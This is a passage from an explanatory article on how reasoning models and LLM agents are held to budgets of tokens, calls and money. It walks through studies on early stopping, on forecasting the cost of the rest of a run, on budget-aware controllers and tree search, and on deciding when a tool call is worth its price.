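The rule based on confidence and stability cost significantly more than the fixed limit in 9 of the 35 combinations, mostly on medical questions and with the cheapest reasoner, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Checks make up a larger share of the total cost when the run itself is cheap. Suppose a run on that model, which costs $0.28 per million output tokens, would end by itself after 600 tokens. A check at 500 tokens can save at most 100, or $0.028 per 1,000 questions. But the check has to read 500 tokens of reasoning and 500 of question and instructions, which costs $0.042 per 1,000 questions, so it loses money even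 if it stops the run.

Choosing the rule on practice questions avoided this problem, and the resulting policy used no more computation than the fixed limit in any combination. Its advantage was largest on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where it saved 60% of the computation, compared with 39% for the fixed limit. But it also lost 2.6 points of accuracy there, compared with 0.8 for the fixed limit, even though the rule had been chosen to lose no more than one point on the practice questions.

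These figures are calculated from recorded runs, so they leave out any delay from pausing a model and any charge for text the provider had already produced when the order to stop arrived. They also exclude the cost of recording the 15,377 full runs that Wang and colleagues used to choose and test the rules, which would be roughly $70 at the average price.

The percentages also depend on what the controlled run is compared with. On the questions where Wang and colleagues could compare them, GPT-6 Luna alone on its low-effort setting cost less than the 1,500-token limit with Jev in all 28 combinations of reasoner and test, and was at least as accurate in 18.

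## Agents that work within a budget

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn it reasons, takes an action such as searching the web or running a program, and reads the result. The resources a task will need are harder to predict than the length of a single answer, because any result can change how much work remains. For example, an edit to one file may break five others. The agent's actions can also cost money or use up stock, so the budget may cover more than tokens.

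### Forecasting the rest of a run

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well agents forecast what they still need to finish a task. (The first author is a different Lin from the two who came up earlier.) They used five models that were current in spring 2026 and four kinds of task:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens;
- Search-R1, questions that take several searches to answer, with a limit of 3,500 tokens;
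- SWE-bench, real faults in software, with a limit of 160 turns;
- Warehouse, a simulation based on a real electronics distributor's sales, with limits on spending, time and storage space.

At every turn except the last, the model either gives a range for what the rest of the task will use or declares that it can't finish within the budget. In runs that succeed, a range scores zero if the true figure lies outside it. Otherwise the score is

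1 − (width of the range)/(true remaining cost), or zero if this is negative.

If the rest of the task takes 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8 and a range of 500 to 1,400 scores 0.1. A range of 1,050 to 1,150 is close but scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000.

The best agents were not always the best forecasters. "Hits" here are ranges that contained the true cost:

| Task | Agent that solved most | Its hits | Agent with most hits | Its hits |
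|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.7 (71.9% solved) | 30.3% | GPT-5.2 Instant (57.8% solved) | 44.3% |
| Search-R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (75.8%) | 23.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71.1%) | 36.5% |
| Sokoban | Claude Opus 4.7 (56.2%) | 46.4% | Claude Opus 4.7 (56.2%) | 46.4% |

The correlation between success at the tasks and quality of forecasts was only about 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no link. (In one place Lin and colleagues give this figure for the ranges, in another for the simpler forecast of whether the agent will succeed.)

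In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On any one kind of task, the weaker models' estimates tended to be more optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, the models still forecast success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their forecasts became sharply more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

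Seeing more of the run did not always improve the forecasts. On Sokoban, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for predicting success or failure was 21.9 points higher over all turns than at the first turn, but on SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B's was 12.5 points lower.

A simple program can also make forecasts from metering alone. If an agent has spent $200,000 in 4 of 11 turns, the program assumes the agent will keep spending $50,000 a turn and forecasts another $350,000 over the remaining 7. In Warehouse, the models mostly forecast storage space better than the program did, especially early in a run, but the program often forecast spending about as well as the models.

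Even these poor forecasts could save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping each run at the first forecast of failure. Depending on the model, this would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would save the most, but it also raised the most false alarms. On Search-R1 the rule would save almost nothing, because the runs usually ended before any forecast of failure.

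Training improved a small model's forecasts of success more than its forecasts of cost. After training on worked examples from Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B predicted success or failure correctly about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. Even after further training by trial and error, only 47% of its predicted ranges contained the true cost, up from 10.5% at the start.

The same model exceeded that 47% elsewhere, reaching 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% on spending in Warehouse. Training the model to give wider ranges can also raise the figure. When ranges extended 1,000 tokens either side of the target, more than 90% contained the actual token use, but ranges that wide are little help in a puzzle with a limit of 2,500 tokens. The skill also transferred poorly, as forecasters tested on a different kind of task scored only 17% to 36% of what they had scored on their original kind.

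### What forecasts from recordings leave out

Lin and colleagues collected all these forecasts from recorded runs. They first let each agent work without a budget constraint, then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model for a forecast. Forecasting itself uses tokens, so if an agent made forecasts during its own run, those tokens would mix with the ones it used for the task. They leave forecasting during a run to future work.

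The experiment therefore doesn't test agents whose forecasts must include the tokens they use for forecasting. Suppose an agent has eight turns left at 300 tokens each, and will write a 100-token forecast after each of the next seven. It will use 2,400 tokens on the task and 700 on forecasts, 3,100 in all. A forecaster that had learned perfectly from recordings would predict 2,400, which is too low by almost a quarter.

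This correction is easy because the number and length of the forecasts are fixed. Accurate forecasts are harder to make if the agent changes its plans in response to them, because the change can make the forecast wrong, just as a program can falsify a prediction of its own running time.

The savings from early stopping also leave out the tokens used for forecasting. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of ten turns, with 1,000 tokens per turn, and 40 of them fail. If it stops every failed run halfway, it saves 200,000 of a million tokens. This takes 740 forecasts, nine in each successful run and five in each failed one. At 200 tokens each, they use 148,000 tokens and reduce the saving from 20% to about 5%. The agent must also read the run's history before each forecast, and the rule will stop a few runs that would have succeeded. Forecasting only every third turn might well save more.

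### One budget for the controller and the workers

Meta's *Thinking Before Thinking* does charge an agent for its control decisions as it makes them. The agent's controller assigns tasks to workers. On proofs and puzzles, a worker is a single model call. On ProgramBench, a test in which the agent must rebuild a program by reading its documentation and running it, a worker is a coding agent that may make many calls. The controller works in cycles of four stages:

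1. Assess: it reads the workers' new results and rewrites a short summary of progress.
2. Propose: it lists possible next steps. It does not see the remaining budget at this stage, so it has less reason to leave out expensive ideas.
3. Evaluate: it weighs the proposals against the remaining budget and selects some of them, or decides to stop.
4. Dispatch: it writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results to show them.

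A stage may take several calls, because the controller can look up earlier work before it decides. Every call counts against one budget:

b(t+1) = b(t) − c(t) − w(t),

where b(t) is the number of calls left at the start of cycle t, c(t) is the number the controller makes in that cycle and w(t) is the number its workers make. If the agent starts with 100 calls, and the first cycle takes six controller calls and five worker calls, 89 remain. MetaCtrl's training reward ignored its controller's tokens, whereas here the controller can deliberate for longer only by leaving less for the workers.

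Meta compared this agent with one under "direct control", which has the same workers but makes each decision in a single call after reading the whole history of the run. These are the average percentages of hidden tests that the rebuilt programs passed on ProgramBench, with a budget of 1,200 calls:

| Model | Four-stage control | Direct control | Model maker's own coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
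| GPT-5.5 | 71.5 | 63.7 | 58.0 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.7 | 46.9 | not tested |

On three reasoning benchmarks, with 100 calls per problem, the four-stage controller scored 3.6 to 4.2 points higher on average than direct control. The two agents differ in the separate stages, the short summary and the controller's access to stored results, so the scores support only the design as a whole. A simpler controller with the same kind of summary might do as well.

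### When a controller pays for itself

A simple model shows how much a controller must improve the workers' results to justify its calls. Suppose each worker call has an independent 2% chance of solving a problem, and the agent always recognises a solution. Ten worker calls then succeed with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If a controller takes four of the ten calls, the other six must each succeed with a probability p such that

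1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰.

This gives p = 3.31%, so to break even the controller must make each worker call about two-thirds more likely to succeed. With a budget of 100 calls, the same four control calls leave 96 for the workers, and the break-even rate falls to 2.08%.

A charge that the agent pays once therefore matters less as the budget grows. But Meta's controller pays in every cycle. Its instructions for the "evaluate" stage put the cost at four calls per cycle, which is the earlier calculation with c + m in a new setting. The required success rate then depends on how much work each cycle starts:

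| Worker calls per cycle | Share of the budget that goes to control | Success rate needed per worker call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 20% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 9% | 2.2% |

These rates don't depend on the number of complete cycles, so a larger budget makes this kind of control more worthwhile only if the controller starts more work per cycle or its decisions become more useful later in the run.

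In Meta's tests, whether the four-stage agent beat direct control depended on the budget. With 400 calls on ProgramBench, it scored 56.6% using Opus 4.8, compared with 62.7% under direct control. With 1,200 calls, it was ahead by 1.9 points. Using GPT-5.5, it was also slightly behind at 400 calls. Recurring overhead alone cannot explain this reversal. The controller probably becomes more useful once the workers have produced results to check, repair and combine. When the budget for GPT-5.5 tripled, the number of worker results grew more than 2.5-fold, and the number of links from earlier results to later work grew nearly fourfold.

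The model also assumes that the agent recognises a solution when it finds one, which real agents often fail to do. *Thinking Before Thinking* treats the chance of success as the product of the chance that a run produces a correct answer and the chance that the agent then submits it. If 80% of runs produce a correct answer and the agent submits it in 70% of those cases, 56% of runs succeed. Raising the submission rate to 85% would raise the success rate to 68%, even if the agent found no more correct answers than before.

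A controller may justify part of the computation it uses by judging answers better than the workers that produce them. Meta asked Gemini 3.1 Pro's workers how confident they were in their proofs. When one proof was correct and another incorrect, the workers' confidence ranked the two correctly 55% of the time, little better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. With GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 the difference was smaller, and the final choice of answer did not always improve. On chess problems, the four-stage agent did worse than direct control. A preliminary look at the runs suggested that further checking sometimes led it to abandon a correct answer.

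### What the extra calls bought

The two agents had the same budget but used different amounts of it. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 216 of its 1,200 calls (18%), and its score stayed near 64% at every budget. The four-stage agents used between 89% and 101% of their calls. (They can exceed the limit because the program enforces it only between cycles and lets running workers finish.) The 7.8-point gain with GPT-5.5 therefore took at least 850 more calls. Whether the gain justified the extra calls depends on the price of a call and the value of a passed test, neither of which the experiment quantifies.

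The instructions probably explain part of this difference. On ProgramBench, the four-stage controller must continue, while budget remains, if another worker would "add more than nothing". The direct-control agent has no such rule. In value-of-computation terms, the rule sets the cost of a call at zero until the budget runs out. That suits a user who has already paid for 1,200 calls and can't use them for anything else, but a user who pays for each call would want the agent to stop much earlier.

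Direct control scored only slightly higher when it made more calls. With Opus 4.8, it made 376 calls at the smallest budget and 768 at the largest, and its score rose from 62.7% to 65.3%.

Agents that make the same number of calls can also use very different amounts of computation. In the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8, the history under direct control passed one million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens, and the model must process all of it for each new decision. The four-stage controller's summary stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands of characters, although each stage may also retrieve earlier results. Counting calls could therefore understate how much computation direct control uses on long runs. *Thinking Before Thinking* draws no conclusions about tokens or running time. Recording costs in dollars, as Wang and colleagues did for reasoning models, would show which agent costs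 less.

### Telling an agent its budget and enforcing it

In Meta's tests, an ordinary program counts the calls and tells the agents how many they have used. Under direct control, the program updates the model after each tenth of the budget and orders it to submit its best answer once nine-tenths is used. If the model doesn't submit an answer before the budget runs out, the program submits the latest worker's result.

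Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, tested how well such messages work without enforcement. They gave agents 765 tasks that required outside tools, such as databases and search services. For each task, the agent had a budget of 50 and could choose among 20 tools, with random prices between 5 and 50 per call. An answer counted only if the agent stayed within the budget.

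| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | Solved | Tokens used | GPT-5 nano: within budget | Solved | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about prices | 34.5% | 19.1% | 1.00 | 24.7% | 18.1% | 1.00 |
| Prices and spending so far in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 0.56 | 87.6% | 48.5% | 0.76 |
| Search that drops any branch the agent can't afford | 100% | 44.9% | 1.14 | 100% | 57.2% | 1.08 |
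| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 1.70 | 100% | 76.0% | 2.40 |

Token use is relative to the first row for the same model. Price information helped a good deal, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on 32.8% of tasks, often by repeating calls that had already failed. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, overspent less often.

Before each paid call, Liu and colleagues' own method, INTENT, simulates the rest of the agent's plan, using a small model to generate plausible tool results. The simulation assumes that every call works, so INTENT accounts for failures by dividing each call's price by the estimated chance that the call returns what the agent needs. A call that costs 10 and works half the time counts as 20, because the agent will need two attempts on average.

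INTENT multiplies the total by a risk factor, 0.5 in these tests, and allows the call if the result fits the remaining budget. Suppose the agent has 40 left and plans two calls. The first costs 12 and works 30% of the time, so it counts as 40. The second costs 20 and works 40% of the time, so it counts as 50. Half of the total is 45, so INTENT blocks the first call even though the prices add up to 32. If the first call worked 60% of the time, it would count as 20, half of the total would be 35, and INTENT would allow it. When INTENT blocks a call, it shows the agent the simulated plan and the estimated chances so that the agent can look for a better plan.

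The agent stays within its budget because a check separate from the forecast blocks any call that costs more than the agent has left. This check needs only metering, and the simpler search in the table also never overspends. Forecasting helps the agent choose calls that leave enough money to finish the task, which would explain why it solves a higher proportion of tasks.

The budget covers the tools' prices but not the controller's tokens. INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agents that were given prices in the prompt. Liu and colleagues also trained its parts on tens of thousands of recorded tool calls. Leaving out the tokens may change little when tools are expensive and tokens are cheap, but if a tool call costs a fraction of a cent, the simulation could cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

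### Letting the budget set the breadth of the search

A controller can use a budget without forecasting costs at all. In Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, the agent answers questions by exploring several lines of research as branches of a tree. After each step, the same language model acts as a critic and scores how much the step added. To choose where to continue, the program gives each open branch a weight of

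V^(1/r),

where V is the branch's value, between 0.1 and 1, and r is the fraction of the budget that remains. The agent has separate limits for tokens and tool calls, and r is the smaller of the two fractions.

Suppose one branch has a value of 0.8 and another 0.4. With the whole budget left, the program chooses the better branch two-thirds of the time. With half left, the exponent is 2 and the program chooses that branch 80% of the time. With a fifth left, it does so 97% of the time. The agent therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on the best branch as the budget runs down. To do this, the program needs only the critic's scores and a measure of the remaining budget.

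With the model GPT-OSS-20B and at most 5 tool calls, this method gave exactly the right answer to 33.8% of questions, averaged over four sets. The comparison method, which runs separate attempts and takes the most common answer, reached 33.4% with up to 20 calls and four times as many tokens. At a budget of 10 calls, Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
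| Separate attempts and a vote | 26.8% |
| Tree, with branches chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree with the critic's scores | 30.9% |
| Tree with the critic's scores and the budget rule | 38.8% |

The tree alone made the results worse because it spread a small budget over too many branches. The budget rule added almost 8 points to the critic's contribution with hardly any extra computation.

Li and colleagues count the critic's output against the same token budget, so these results reflect what it writes. They set no limit on what it reads. In their cost estimate, the agent reads ten tokens for every one it writes, and at the prices they assume for GPT-OSS-20B, the reading costs about twice as much as the writing. Searches account for over 90% of the total cost.

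They also prove that the method reaches an answer with any desired probability if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes that some line of research makes steady progress and that the number of open branches stays limited. The required budget can be far larger than those they tested. With ten open branches, progress of 0.1 per step and the most favourable exponent, guaranteeing an answer with 95% probability takes nearly 2,000 steps. In practice, the program uses a simpler rule to ensure an answer. If the agent has none when its tool calls run out or only a fifth of its tokens remain, the program makes it answer from the best branch so far.

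### Choosing which calls deserve the money

A budget may also cover many separate questions, and the agent must then decide which ones justify a tool call. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in seven models, using a web search and a calculator. (This Wu is not the one who tested halting in looped models.) They ran each question without the tool, with the tool, and with the model free to choose whether to use it. Comparing the first two results shows whether a call was worth making.

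On 500 requests to describe a person, product or other subject, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.61 for accuracy without searching and 0.76 when it always searched. When it could choose whether to search, it did so for 30% of the requests and scored 0.72. With the best possible choices, it would have searched for 61% and scored 0.81. Searching lowered the score in about a third of the cases where the model already did well without it.

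Wu and colleagues also put budgets in the prompt. The prompt gave the price of a search, the total budget for 500 questions, and the number of questions answered and searches made so far. A budget of $10,000 at $100 per search, for example, allowed 100 searches. One version of the prompt also gave the number of searches left, while another left the model to work it out. The information had uneven effects and sometimes made the models' choices worse. Models often exceeded the budget even when the prompt gave the number of searches left.

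As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a model's internal numbers whether it needs help with a question. An outside program then gave the available calls to the questions with the greatest predicted need. With enough calls for 40% of the descriptions, the method raised Gemma3-27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Llama3.2-3B's from 0.64 to 0.67. It didn't change GPT-OSS-120B's score at that budget, and lowered it from 0.68 to 0.66 when there were calls for 20%.

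This comparison gives the network an advantage. The program ranks all the questions before it allocates any calls, whereas the questions the models choose themselves get calls in order until the budget runs out. An agent that meets its questions one at a time can't rank them this way, so it would need a forecast of how many later questions will be worth a call.

Predicting need was also easier than predicting benefit. A model's need for help depends only on the model and the question, but the benefit of a search also depends on what the search will return and how well the model will use it. When Wu and colleagues trained networks to predict the benefit directly, the improvements were small and inconsistent. To get the training labels, they had to run every question both with and without the tool, which meant making the calls that a budget is meant to avoid.
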